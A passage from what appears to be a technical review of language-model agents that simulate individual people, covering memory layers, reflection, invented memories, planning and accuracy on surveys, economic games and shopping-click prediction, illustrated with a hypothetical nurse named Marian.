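Observations alone don't let an agent generalise. The researchers asked Klaus, a student in the village, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to go on, he picked Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because he had met him most often, even though they only ever saw each other in passing.

*Generative Agents* introduced *reflection* to fix this. In a reflection, the model writes general conclusions from stored memories, and the harness saves them as new memories:

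1. The harness adds up the importance ratings of the latest events. When the sum passes 150, it starts a reflection. Nineteen events rated 8 are enough, or 76 rated 2. In the village this happened two or three times a day.
2. It shows the model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most important general questions that they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
3. It uses each question as a search query and retrieves the relevant entries, including earlier reflections.
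4. It asks the model for five insights from these entries, each with the numbers of the entries that support it.
5. It stores each insight in the stream with pointers to its evidence.

One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. When his memory included reflections, Klaus chose Maria, another student who works hard on her research. Reflections can also draw on earlier reflections, so the conclusions become more general as the simulation goes on.

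Klaus is fictional, so any sensible conclusion about him will do, and the village's human judges rated only how believable its characters were. A conclusion about a real person can be false. From the drives to the chemist, the promise about the gate and a weekly phone call, a model would probably conclude that Marian is devoted to her mother. She may instead act mostly out of guilt and resent it. Both accounts fit the observations, but they would lead to different answers if a survey asked whether grown-up children should have to look after their parents. Once the harness has stored one account, later searches return it alongside things that really happened. The pointers at least let a builder check how much evidence supports it.

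### The whole transcript in the prompt

When Park and colleagues began simulating real people in 2024, they gave GPT-4o the whole interview transcript for every question instead of searching the life record for relevant parts, as they had before. This was possible because a typical transcript has only about 12,000 words, including the interviewer's.

They kept a form of reflection, called *expert reflection*. GPT-4o read each transcript as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote notes in each role. For each question, the model chose the expert whose field fitted best, and the harness attached that expert's notes to the transcript. A question about the death penalty might call for the political scientist, and a game with money for the behavioural economist. Unlike in the village, the model wrote its notes once, before the first question,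 and drew on the complete transcript.

The November 2026 revision drops the expert notes. Claude Opus 5.5 gets a single prompt with the participant's material and the questions, and "no other scaffolding". A check with 50 participants gives some idea of how much the notes had helped. The researchers gave the current version of GPT-4o the transcripts without notes, and it got 66% of the survey answers right, against 67% for the 2024 runs with notes on the same people. The model version also differed between the runs, because the check was meant to test whether GPT-4o had changed since 2024. Still, the one-point gap suggests that the notes added little.

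One good reason to show the model everything is that a search finds passages that resemble the question, and the useful passage often doesn't. One participant's view on prayer in schools followed from a remark that nobody should dictate how others live their lives, which shares hardly a word with the question. Across the personality inventory, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the transcripts stated a participant's self-rating for only 2.6% of the items, but stated or implied it for 53%. Few people tell an interviewer how easily they get nervous, but it comes out in what they say about work, money and their children. A search that returned three passages would miss most of this.

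The approach becomes impractical for longer records. Someone who sends 40 messages a day of ten words each writes about 1.5 million words in ten years, as much as 120 interview transcripts. Sending all of it with every question would be expensive, even when it fits in the prompt. A sensible compromise is to always keep an interview in the prompt and search only the messages and the log.

Searching or cutting a record doesn't always make an agent much less accurate. The interview agents lost only about two points on the survey when the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript. But averages over 150 questions hide the cases in which one sentence decides the answer, as the sentence about the chemist does for the high street.

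### Memories in layers

Builders with very long records usually compress them. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that compressing a memory often matters more than accumulating it. A recent example is the system that Mao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Mem*, built for assistants that talk to the same user over many sessions. It turns the conversations into three layers:

- Facts. The model summarises each exchange in a sentence or so, and the harness stores it with the time and with links to facts of similar meaning.
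- Scenes. A clustering algorithm groups the linked facts, and the model describes each group, for example dining out with friends who love spicy food.
- The persona. From all the scenes, the model distils a profile under five headings: basic information, interests, personality, values and relationships.

A search can return items from any layer. If it finds a fact, the harness adds the scene the fact belongs to, and if it finds a scene, the harness adds the facts that fit it best.

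Errors can grow when the agent clusters facts into scenes. Mao and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for mild recipes but once looks for spicy dishes because friends are coming to dinner. The clustering step may turn that one evening into a rule that the user prefers spicy food when eating out. A second model step therefore compares each scene with the persona. Where they conflict, it leaves the facts unchanged and adds a correction to the scene, in this case that the user has mild tastes.

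Mao and colleagues tested the system on LoCoMo, a collection of 50 long dialogues with 7,512 questions about what the speakers said. The dialogues average 305 turns over 20 sessions. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 25.08 | 17.41 |
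| Passages from a plain similarity search | 44.67 | 38.20 |
| Memories from Mem0, a store that the model edits as it goes | 45.08 | 35.99 |
| Memories from Bi-Mem | 49.74 | 42.51 |

The first row seems to contradict the interview study, because the whole conversation gave poor results even though it is shorter than an interview transcript. But the tasks differ, since LoCoMo mostly asks for particular details and a survey asks for one option out of a few. The model also matters. When Park and colleagues used whole transcripts, GPT-4o mini was 6.8 points less accurate than GPT-4o. The gap between OpenAI's cheaper and full-size models was 2.0 points in the GPT-5 generation and 1.2 points for GPT-6. A builder using a current model needs search much less than the scores in the table suggest.

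LoCoMo tests recall, which is reasonable for an assistant. Language models with invented personas wrote its dialogues and people then edited them, so it can't test whether a system predicts a real person's next answer. The correction step in Bi-Mem needs particular care in individual simulation, because a person's stable differences from other people are mostly specific to the question and don't follow from a general tendency. Marian's persona layer would describe a Labour voter who cycles and probably likes quiet streets. The scene in which she wants cars on the high street conflicts with this, so the correction step would flag the view that sets her apart from other cycling nurses. If the correction records that Marian supports less traffic in general, the model will be more likely to give the wrong answer. Recording that she makes an exception for her mother's sake would explain the contradiction.

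A digital twin would do better to go back to the facts before correcting anything. A single dinner with friends is only weak evidence for a rule about the person, but a drive to the chemist every other Friday is strong evidence, even if it fits badly with the other facts.

### Can invented memories help?

Most people have no transcript or archive from which to build an agent's memory. *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) starts from a brief description, such as a 35-year-old scientist in New York, and has a language model invent the life that led up to it. Tang and Guo argue that a fixed profile is a poor guide to behaviour because the same trait can have different causes. Someone who is cautious because a friend once defrauded them will act differently from someone who grew up in a cautious family.

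One program invents an agent's memories in three stages. First it fills in basic facts, such as where the person grew up, looks up the historical background for each year of the person's life, and invents relatives and friends. Next it sets milestones that the person must have passed to fit the description and divides the life into periods between them. Finally it writes the memories at three levels of detail: a short first-person summary of each period, a paragraph on each habit or recurring event, and scenes for a few decisive moments. Several model-driven characters act out these scenes turn by turn, and the scenes include the main character's private thoughts. The agent can then search the memories as if the events had happened.

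Tang and Guo compared invented memories with five other ways of describing a character, using PersonaGym, a benchmark that scores role-playing on five aspects, each out of 5. With GPT-5.4 Mini, agents given invented memories averaged 4.608, against 4.351 for the best alternative. Nearly all of that difference comes from the character's habits of speech, where they scored 4.263 against 3.033. They did worse than the same alternative on toxicity control, scoring 4.519 against 4.922. With a Gemini model, their average lead was smaller, 4.713 against 4.616. Tang and Guo also report gains on SimulatorArena, which tests whether agents behave like real users trying to complete a task.

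These results are about playing a convincing person. Whether invented memories can help to match a particular one is a different matter, and part of the answer is mathematical. Tang and Guo define the memories as a sample drawn from the possible lives that fit the description. The model consults nothing else about the individual. In that case a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies:

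I(person's answer; invented memories) ≤ I(person's answer; description)

Here I stands for *mutual information*, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The invented life can't reveal more about Marian than the description did. It might still improve a prediction by helping the model use the description, just as working through a problem on paper helps without adding facts. But it also adds details that are probably false. If the program runs twice on "a divorced district nurse in Preston who votes Labour", one version of Marian may have lost her savings to her husband, while the other may have left him for a colleague. The two would answer a question about trust differently, and neither answer would be based on the real divorce.

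The agent also cannot distinguish invented memories from real ones. If it writes to Marian's sister, it may mention a childhood dog that never existed. Invented memories did not help much in simulating groups either. Characters that a model made up from scratch matched a real survey slightly worse than a single demographic fact did.

Invented memories have some legitimate uses even when the target is a real person. A builder can test the harness on an invented Marian without exposing anybody's private life. The program could also propose memories for the person to confirm, correct or reject, and the corrections would then be real data. But a builder should not fill gaps in the record of a real life with invented entries and leave them unmarked.

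### What the person noticed and forgot

Even with a real record, Marian's agent should remember only what she remembers, in the way she remembers it, because her own recall is imperfect.

The builder first has to decide what the agent stores. In the village, the harness saves everything a character perceives, and *Step-Level Preference Learning* similarly gives its agents every event within a certain distance. But two people who walk down the same street remember different things. A cyclist may notice the bicycle racks, while Marian on a Friday notices how far it is from the car park to the chemist. An interview transcript has the advantage of containing only what the participant noticed, remembered and was willing to say. A camera or phone log isn't filtered this way, so the builder has to do the selecting.

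Some agents are also built to forget. *GATSim* includes a forgetting mechanism and lets recency decay exponentially, as the village did. *MemoryForge* takes its rules from psychology. It writes no memories from before the age of three, because adults remember almost nothing from then, and it places most of its detailed scenes in the last five years. These rules describe people in general, so they can miss how Marian's own memory works. She may forget birthdays, recall every unkind thing her former husband's family said, and not realize that she has told her sister the same story twice.

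When an agent simulates a person's decisions, that person's inaccurate memories can matter more than the correct record. Marian's son has said five times that he might come over and has come once. A harness that searches her messages will find one visit in five, and a model that reasons from that figure will recommend that she go for a ride. Marian keeps the afternoon free, perhaps because she remembers him coming about half the time. To reproduce her decision, the agent needs to work from what she remembers.

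A builder can store two kinds of memory entry, what happened and what the person believes happened, each with its date and source. The events come from messages, calendars and receipts, and the beliefs come from interviews. The agent should use the beliefs to answer questions about the person's opinions or plans.

Recall benchmarks such as LoCoMo would mark the agent wrong for repeating Marian's errors. A suitable test would ask the target person about events from the past year, check her answers against the records and see whether the agent makes the same mistakes. This is worthwhile because people's answers about their own lives are inconsistent. In the interview study, participants answered the same questions about facts and behaviour two weeks apart, and their two sets of answers agreed with a κ of only 0.63.

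### When the person changes

A profile also becomes less accurate over time. Park and colleagues' agents that had both the interview and the survey answers matched 72.8% of participants' first-round survey answers and 70.7% of the answers they gave two weeks later. Agents with only demographic facts barely changed, from 60.4% to 60.3%. Some of the drop reflects participants' mood on the first day, and we can't tell from two rounds how much of the rest is a real change of mind.

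The simplest way to keep a memory up to date is to replace old entries with new ones. Mem0 lets the model add, update or delete memories, which works well for an assistant that has to know the user's current address. Replacement works less well for opinions, because people often answer differently without having changed their minds.

Suppose Marian ticks 2 on the statement about closing the high street, then 4 a month later. The average answer is 3.4, so her deviations are −1.4 and +0.6. Ahn and colleagues estimated that about 61% of the variation in such deviations is stable and the rest is noise. If that figure holds for this question and her view hasn't changed, the best estimate of her stable deviation from a single answer is 0.61 times that answer's deviation. With two answers, it is 0.76 times the average of the two deviations (0.76 is 2 × 0.61 ÷ (1 + 0.61)).

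| What the memory keeps | Estimated deviation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first answer | −0.85 | 2.5 |
| Only the new answer | +0.37 | 3.8 |
| Both | −0.30 | 3.1 |

If the agent overwrote the old answer, a single new one would move its prediction from one side of the average to the other. Keeping both is more cautious, and a single odd answer will count for less as the store gains more answers.

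The calculation fails if Marian has changed her mind, since the old answer is then out of date. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether she has, but events in her life may be. Suppose her mother moves into a flat next to the chemist in April. Marian no longer has a reason to want cars on the high street, and the agent should expect a new answer before anybody asks her. To do so, it has to know that her opinion depended on the Friday trips. The pointers in *Generative Agents* offer a way to record this. If the store has an entry that Marian opposes the closure because of the trips, with a pointer to them, the harness can find every conclusion based on the trips once they end and have the model reconsider it.

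Language models are not yet good at predicting whether a person will change their mind. In the *HugAgent* interviews about health care, GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss.

In a long simulation, a change can also come from the agent itself. If it wrongly has Marian skip the gate for three weekends, the log will record all three, and the next reflection may conclude that she has grown distant from her mother. The agent will then plan her later weekends on that basis. *MicroVerse* (2026) introduces an instrument for measuring this kind of drift in long simulations with many agents. A builder can limit the damage by storing the life record and the log separately, allowing only news from the real Marian to change the life record, and starting each new simulation with an empty log.

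## Does the agent need to reason and plan as the person does?

An agent with a good profile and memory still has to work out what Marian would do from the information it has about her. Builders call this step planning, but they use the word for several different tasks. Suppose Marian's car fails its annual inspection on a Wednesday, and she needs it on Friday to drive her mother to the chemist.

- *Task planning* means finding a good way to get something done. A competent assistant would ring several garages and book the cheapest one that can finish by Thursday evening.
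- *Prediction* is an outsider's reasoning about what Marian will do. Her messages show that she has used the same garage for eleven years, even after it overcharged her, so she will probably ring it again.
- *Personal deliberation* is Marian's own reasoning. She dreads the bill, puts off the call until Thursday lunchtime, and then rings the old garage because the owner knew her father.

An agent that predicts from Marian's habits and one that reproduces her reasoning would choose the same garage, so a survey question about where she will take the car couldn't distinguish them. They could differ if the garage were fully booked. Her habits would then give the first agent no further basis for a prediction, but the second, if it reproduces her loyalty to the owner, might have her ask him whom he would trust with the car. Reproducing her reasoning is hard to verify, though, because nobody can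 observe it directly, and a model can always write convincing thoughts for her that may be wrong.

### Subjective and empathetic planning

In the survey by Mou and colleagues, the closest match to personal deliberation is *subjective planning*, in which the agent reasons from the thoughts and feelings of its role. Builders either fine-tune a model on a character's inner monologues or prompt it to reason from the character's beliefs before it acts. In *empathetic planning*, the agent reasons from what someone else is feeling or likely to do.

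Mou and colleagues record planning in seven works. Four use empathetic planning and three use subjective planning. Two of those three simulate characters and the third simulates types of people, so the 2024 survey had no example of subjective planning for a private individual.

Simulating Marian requires both kinds. She leaves her son out of the text to her sister because she expects her sister to disapprove. To reproduce this, the agent has to infer what Marian thinks her sister feels, which may differ from what her sister really feels. If Marian is mistaken, an agent that reasoned correctly about the sister could still get Marian's message wrong.

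### A day planned from the top down

The best-known planning mechanism in the field comes from *Generative Agents*, the simulated village of 2023. It works from the whole day down to the minute:

1. Each morning, the harness gives the model a description of the character and a summary of the previous day, and asks for the new day in broad strokes. Eddy Lin, a music student and the pharmacist's son, gets up at eight, goes to classes at ten, composes from one to five, and is in bed by eleven.
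2. The harness stores this outline in the memory stream, so that later searches can return plans along with observations.
3. The model splits the outline into blocks of about an hour, and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's afternoon of composing now includes a snack at four o'clock and a short walk at five past.
4. As the game runs, the harness tells the model what the character has just noticed and asks whether he should carry on or react. When Eddy's father sees him walking in the garden, he may decide to ask about the composition. The model then rewrites the rest of the father's schedule from that moment.

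The plan keeps the character's actions consistent over time. Without one, the student Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was a sensible choice each time the model was asked. Human judges found the characters less believable without reflection, and even less believable with neither reflection nor planning.

Believability was the right test for people who don't exist, but an agent simulating Marian has to match what she does. The broad outline of her day would be the weakest point, because a model given only her job and age will fill her Saturday with things that nurses of her age typically do. A record of several real Saturdays would help more than finer time steps. A builder could test the agent by asking Marian to keep a diary for a few weekends and comparing it with the agent's schedule. The schedule would have to be more accurate than assuming she will repeat the previous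 Saturday.

Step 4 is harder to get right for a real person. Some people drop their plans when a friend calls, while others finish the washing-up first. In the village, this choice depends on the model's general standard of reasonable behaviour, because the harness has no record of how readily a particular character changes plans.

### Four steps to a survey answer

An agent that answers a questionnaire has no day to plan, but it can still reason before it answers. In 2024, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o read the interview transcript and work through four steps for each survey question:

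1. Describe the kind of person who would choose each option.
2. For each option, argue why this participant might choose it.
3. Weigh these arguments and say which option fits best.
4. Predict the participant's answer.

For questions with numeric answers, the model described the kind of person who would answer at each end of the range, then went straight to weighing the two.

This is prediction in the sense above, because the model is prompted to predict what the participant will choose and can do so without imitating how she decides. Real respondents may take a few seconds over a survey item, and few would work out an argument for every option.

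Step 1 could mislead the model about someone like Marian. On the statement about closing the high street, the model might write that people who agree are cyclists and city dwellers who care about the environment, and that people who disagree are shopkeepers and keen motorists. Marian is much more like the first group, so the model might predict that she agrees. Step 2 could correct this, because the model has to look for a reason why she in particular might disagree, and the transcript provides one in her Fridays at the chemist. Arguing for the unlikely options is therefore the most useful part of the procedure when a person's views differ from those of similar people.

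The November 2026 revision has no such steps and has Claude Opus 5.5 return only the chosen option. In a trial with 64 participants, Park and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between prompt variants.

None of this proves that reasoning is useless. Claude Opus 5.5 ran at a medium reasoning setting, so it worked through the problem before answering, even though the prompt didn't tell it how. The model probably now does some of the reasoning that prompts used to spell out.

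### What would change her mind?

An agent may need little more than the right passage from Marian's interview to answer a question about her present views, but it needs some understanding of why she holds them to predict how she would respond to a new situation. *HugAgent*, the benchmark built from interviews about health care, surveillance cameras and housing density, tests the two abilities separately.

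Li and colleagues recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. In a questionnaire, each participant gave a stance from 1 to 10 and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons mattered to it. A chatbot then interviewed them, collecting 8 to 20 questions and answers per person. Of the 1,742 resulting test items, 356 ask the model to infer something the person already believes, such as whether more reliable technology would make them favour cameras. The other 1,386 ask it to predict what the person's stance or reasons would be if the facts were different, a question the questionnaire also asked.

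Because participants rated their reasons, the benchmark tests a little of their deliberation as well as their conclusions. But the ratings are self-reported, and Li and colleagues warn that participants may simplify or rationalise.

The table shows the share of correct predictions. Only exact matches count as correct for current beliefs, but near misses also count for changed facts. The last column shows how often the model correctly predicted a rise, a fall or no change.

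| | Current beliefs | Answers under changed facts | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 76.4% | 67.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 73.4% | 67.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 77.2% | 59.0% | 76.9% |
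| The same Qwen model with the memory design of *Generative Agents* | 76.2% | 58.2% | 76.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 17.9% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% | 46.7% |

The best models come within 8 points of the participants on current beliefs but are 17 points behind on changed facts. Noise in the participants' answers can't explain why the models do worse on changed facts, because the participants were about equally consistent on both tasks. The human benchmark is uncertain, though, since it is based on only 13 people.

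On current beliefs, GPT-4o closes about 47% of the gap between a baseline that gives the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. Under changed facts it closes about 18%, and Qwen closes almost none. The baseline is also weak. Its average error under changed facts is larger than that of random guessing, which would be very unlikely if it used a separate typical answer for each question. The mean answer to each question would probably have been harder to beat.

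More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort did no better than Llama 3.3, an ordinary open model, on either task. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that more reasoning closes the gap. Adding the village's memory design to Qwen didn't help either, changing its scores by a point or less.

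Most of the models' mistakes about change come from failing to predict that a view would change at all. On health care, GPT-4o did no better than chance at predicting whether a view would change. Qwen was right about this only 33% of the time, though it was right about the direction 84% of the time. A score that low on a yes-or-no question comes from a consistent error. Li and colleagues call the models "change-averse" because they predict that people's views will stay the same unless the evidence for a change is strong.

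The same weakness could affect a day plan. When the harness prompts the model to decide whether a character should carry on or react, the model has to judge whether something new is enough to change what the person does. If models misjudge this for opinions about cameras, there is little reason to trust them to predict whether Marian would cancel her shopping when her mother rings.

More interview material hardly helped on average and seldom helped in individual cases. In 43% of cases (one participant on one subject), the model's accuracy on changed facts was the same however much of the interview it received. In each subject, the full interview gave the best predictions for only 2 of the 54 participants. Removing the few most informative exchanges did more harm than replacing later ones with unrelated text. For cameras and health care, longer interviews also made the model more confident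 in its wrong answers.

Given another participant's interview on the same subject, GPT-4o got 39.3% right under changed facts, about the same as with no interview. Both scores are below random guessing. So the person's own interview carries information, but part of its value comes from correcting the model's poor default.

In *HugAgent*, participants say what they would think if the facts were different, and some may be wrong about that. A stricter test would be to ask them again after the facts change.

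### Games with real money

In the economic games, the agent must also predict a choice for which its profile has no ready answer. Richer profiles did not help Park and colleagues' agents here. Their error stayed close to 0.28, the error from predicting the average choice for everyone. The older GPT-4o agents, which used the four-step procedure, did no better than that prediction either.

The profiles gave the model very little to reason from. Claude Opus 5.5 searched 200 transcripts for clues to how each person would play. It found no direct statement of this in any transcript, and it found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases (1% for the prisoner's dilemma).

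The agents' average choices show what happened instead:

| | Money sent in the trust game | Money put into the public pot | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice that earns the player most | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Participants | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| Agents with no information about the person | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Agents with demographics | 54% | 56% | 98% |
| Agents with the interview | 51% | 54% | 75% |
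| Agents with the interview and survey answers | 52% | 56% | 70% |

With no information about the person, the model splits its money evenly and always cooperates. Adding profiles hardly changed the even splits. It brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma much closer to the human figure, though this improvement did not hold for individuals.

Since 64% of participants cooperated, predicting that everybody will cooperate is wrong 36% of the time. The agents with demographics did almost exactly this, and their error was 0.37. The interview agents predicted that 75% would cooperate. If they had picked those people at random, they would have been wrong in 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 43% of cases. Their actual error was 0.40, so they identified defectors slightly better than chance, but not well enough to make up for the cooperators they wrongly predicted would defect. As a result, the interview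 agents came closer to the overall cooperation rate but were less accurate about individuals.

### What hyper-rationality means

Park and colleagues trace the failure in the games to *hyper-rationality*, the pull towards textbook rational choices, which they measure in three steps:

1. For each game, find the choice that would earn the player the most, given how the other participants really played.
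2. Compare the agents' average choice with the participants' average. Count the difference only if the agents are closer to the choice that earns the most.
3. Average the result over the five games.

In most of the games, the selfish choice earns the most. The exception is the first move in the trust game. Participants in the second role returned 47% of the tripled money on average, so a player who sends all $3 can expect about $4.23 back, and a rational player should send everything.

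By this measure the agents with demographics scored 0.042, and the combined profile did not improve the score. Even the participants' own second round scored 0.013 when compared with their first, because people also moved slightly towards the choices that earn the most.

Most of the agents' score comes from one game, in which agents with demographics put 56% into the public pot and participants put in 74%. Averaged over five games, that difference of 0.18 contributes 0.036 to the total of 0.042. In the trust game, the same agents sent less than people did and so earned less than they could have. In the prisoner's dilemma, they almost always cooperated, the opposite of what a textbook rational actor would do. The measure doesn't count either error because both move away from the choice that earns the most.

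"Hyper-rational" therefore describes these agents' play poorly. They seem to follow a few fixed defaults, some of which happen to look selfish. When Park and colleagues counted differences in either direction, the combined profile closed 42% of the gap between the demographic agents and the participants, and almost all of that reduction came in the prisoner's dilemma.

In their mega-study, Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to have perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, such as those about fees and surcharges, while the people they simulated did not. The twins also had better intuition about numbers and were more likely to consider what the platform would recommend next when choosing what to watch online.

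The twins also failed to reproduce two well-known quirks of human choice. Suppose Marian is choosing between a light, expensive bicycle and a heavy, cheap one. If the shop adds a third that costs as much as the light one but weighs more, people become more likely to buy the light one, although nobody wants the new model. This is the *attraction effect*. If the shop instead adds an even lighter and more expensive bicycle, the original light one becomes the middle option and gains buyers, which is the *compromise effect*.

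Peng and colleagues suggest that the model can't set its own knowledge aside. They compare this to the curse of knowledge, people's difficulty in imagining that they don't know something they do. Each profile included answers from tests of cognitive ability, so the model had plenty of evidence about what a person tended to get wrong. To use that evidence, it would have had to deliberately give the same wrong answer the person would give.

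The twins made some use of this evidence. Their correlations across people were higher than average on cognitive outcomes, so they could partly predict who would do better than whom. This suggests that their overall level of performance is the larger problem, and that a small sample of real answers could correct it where the twins still differ from one another. This correction can't work where every twin gives the right answer, because their scores no longer differ.

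Familiar experiments can hide the problem. The twins showed a default effect only in the classic experiment, which suggests that an agent can appear irrational in a human way just by repeating what the literature reports about people.

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation for the money games, that interviews reveal people's values better than they reveal behaviour under real incentives. Some people are generous mainly when others are watching, and a life story may not distinguish them from people who are generous anyway. The researchers propose, but have not yet tried, adding a short test of *social value orientation*, in which a person makes hypothetical choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The test closely resembles the dictator game, so any improvement in predicting that game would partly come from the resemblance.

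### Writing down goals and values

Instead of hoping that the model will infer Marian's motives, a builder can write them down. Li and colleagues provide a simple notation for this. A belief consists of a stance *s* from 1 to 10 and a set of weights *w* that show how much each reason matters. When new evidence *e* arrives, an update rule *U* turns the old belief into a new one:

(new stance, new weights) = U((old stance, old weights), e)

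The reasons can also form a causal map, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and a plus or minus sign on each arrow. In Marian's map, closing the high street leads to a quieter ride, which raises her support a little. The closure also makes it harder for her mother to reach the chemist, which lowers her support a lot. If her mother moved next door to the chemist, the second path would vanish and the map would predict more support. This addresses the models' main weakness, because the map shows when a change in the facts should matter to this person.

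The chatbot in *HugAgent* builds a map like this during the interview and uses it to decide what to ask next. The models in the comparison received the questions and answers without the map, so the study doesn't show whether a map would improve their predictions.

Other designs give the agent its own motives. In a 2024 study of trust games, Xie and colleagues had agents state their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding how much money to send. But the agents were invented characters, so the researchers could compare them only with typical human behaviour.

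Two studies from 2026 did use real individuals. The agents in *Answering the persona, not the person* had each respondent's own answers about personal values and still predicted that person's attitudes poorly. A list of values shows what someone cares about, but not which value takes priority when two conflict. Marian could truthfully tick both "caring for the environment" and "looking after family", and the model would have to guess which one matters more to her on the high street question.

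Deng and colleagues' purchase study went further by including in its profile two motives and a rule for when each one counts. The gain in accuracy was modest and came from one kind of decision. But the procedure kept a motive only if it improved predictions of what people chose, whereas a model's own account of somebody's values need not be tested this way.

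## How well does the agent act, beyond answering questionnaires?

A researcher can only check what an agent outputs, however it reasons. Mou and colleagues call the range of possible outputs the *action domain*. In a closed domain, the researcher fixes the options in advance, such as the five boxes of a survey item, a rating, a sum between $0 and $5 or the buttons on a web page. In an open domain, the agent can do almost anything, as in a conversation, a social media post or free movement around a simulated village. Of the 50 works in their table, 29 use only open actions, 15 use only closed ones and 6 use both.

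The choice between closed and open actions determines what a test can measure. With closed actions, the researcher only has to check whether the agent and the person picked the same option, but the list of options gives the agent a hint. If Marian's sister texts "shopping, bike or Mum's gate?", an agent can pick the gate even if it would never have thought of it. With open actions, the agent has to think of the gate itself, but a person or another language model must then judge whether "gate I suppose, if the knee behaves" means the same as "doing Mum's gate". The judge's mistakes become part of the agent's score.

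Many everyday tasks mix the two. Each page of an online shop has a limited number of buttons, but the search box accepts any text.

### One answer or a probability for each option

Even on a single survey item, an agent can act in two ways. It can name one option, or it can give a probability for every option. Suppose two agents answer for Marian on whether the council should close the high street to cars:

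| Option | Cautious agent | Confident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Disagree | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Agree | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Strongly agree | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If each had to name one option, both would say "disagree", and no test of single answers could tell them apart. With probabilities, a researcher can use the Brier score, where lower is better:

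Brier score = Σ (probability of the option − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the option Marian ticks and 0 for the others. If she ticks "disagree", the cautious agent scores 0.39 and the confident one 0.01. If she ticks "agree", they score 0.99 and 1.77. People don't always repeat their answers, so suppose that over many occasions Marian chooses each option exactly as often as the cautious agent predicts. Both agents would then match her 45% of the time, but the cautious one would have the better average Brier score, 0.71 compared with 0.97.

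Probabilities also explain why it is hard to match one person and a whole population with the same output. To match Marian as often as possible, the agent should name her most likely answer, which is right 45% of the time. An answer drawn at random according to the probabilities would be right only 0.20² + 0.45² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 29% of the time. But if a hundred people had these same probabilities and each one's agent named the most likely answer, all hundred agents would disagree with the proposal, while about twenty of the people would support it. Asking each digital twin for only one answer may cause part of the missing variety among twins.

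A builder can ask the model to state a probability for each option, or read the probability the model computes for each one. Running the agent many times and counting its answers is less reliable, because a model's answers vary far less between runs than the answers of real people with the same profile. Whichever method the builder uses, the researcher has to check the probabilities against many real answers. Among options to which the agent gives 45%, the person should have chosen about 45%.

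### Predicting a shopper's next click

Records of what people did allow a more demanding test of an agent than a questionnaire does. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited frequent Amazon customers who installed a browser extension and shopped as usual for four weeks. The extension recorded their clicks, searches, scrolling and the pages they saw, and occasionally asked why they had just done something. The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their circumstances, shopping habits and personality, and some gave a 20-minute interview. In total, 51 people contributed 692 shopping sessions.

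The researchers removed scrolls, which made up two thirds of the recorded actions, and kept clicks, typing and leaving. They tested four models on 902 actions by 15 of the shoppers. For each action, the model received the pages so far, the earlier actions, any reasons the shopper had given and the shopper's profile. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the same button, or the same search words in the same box.

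| Model | Everything | Without the profile | Without the profile or the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

The profile didn't help any of the models predict the exact action. With it, GPT-4.1 was slightly better at predicting what kind of action came next but clearly worse at predicting whether the session would end in a purchase. Its 22% score therefore comes from the page and the session so far, which would look the same for anyone who had taken the same path. OPeRA tests models on real people, but its results give no sign that the models used what was individual about them. All four models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

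Most mistakes were clicks on the wrong button, including 548 of GPT-4.1's 708 errors. Shoppers left the shop 40 times in the test, but GPT-4.1 predicted this only 29 times and was right 5 times, while Claude and Llama never predicted it.

A larger study, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness. It used 31,865 Amazon sessions, containing 230,965 actions, from 3,526 customers who had agreed to data collection. The models were given only the current session and no customer profiles, so the study measures how well they predict shoppers in general. The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.9% of actions exactly. A much smaller model fine-tuned on other sessions reached 17.3%.

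The customers bought something in 14% of the sessions, but the prompted models bought far more often. Lu and colleagues scored these endings with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real purchases and predicts few that didn't happen. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.0% and the fine-tuned model scored 33.9%. A program that always predicted a purchase would score about 24% if the test sessions had the same share of purchases as the whole dataset.

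The models also shopped differently from the customers. Customers searched 2.8 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter, because they kept correcting and rewording their searches. Prompted models tended to keep their first search and narrow the results with filters. In one session, the customer typed "tee conector" and then searched again with the right spelling, while Claude, given the same session, clicked on a product in the first set of results.

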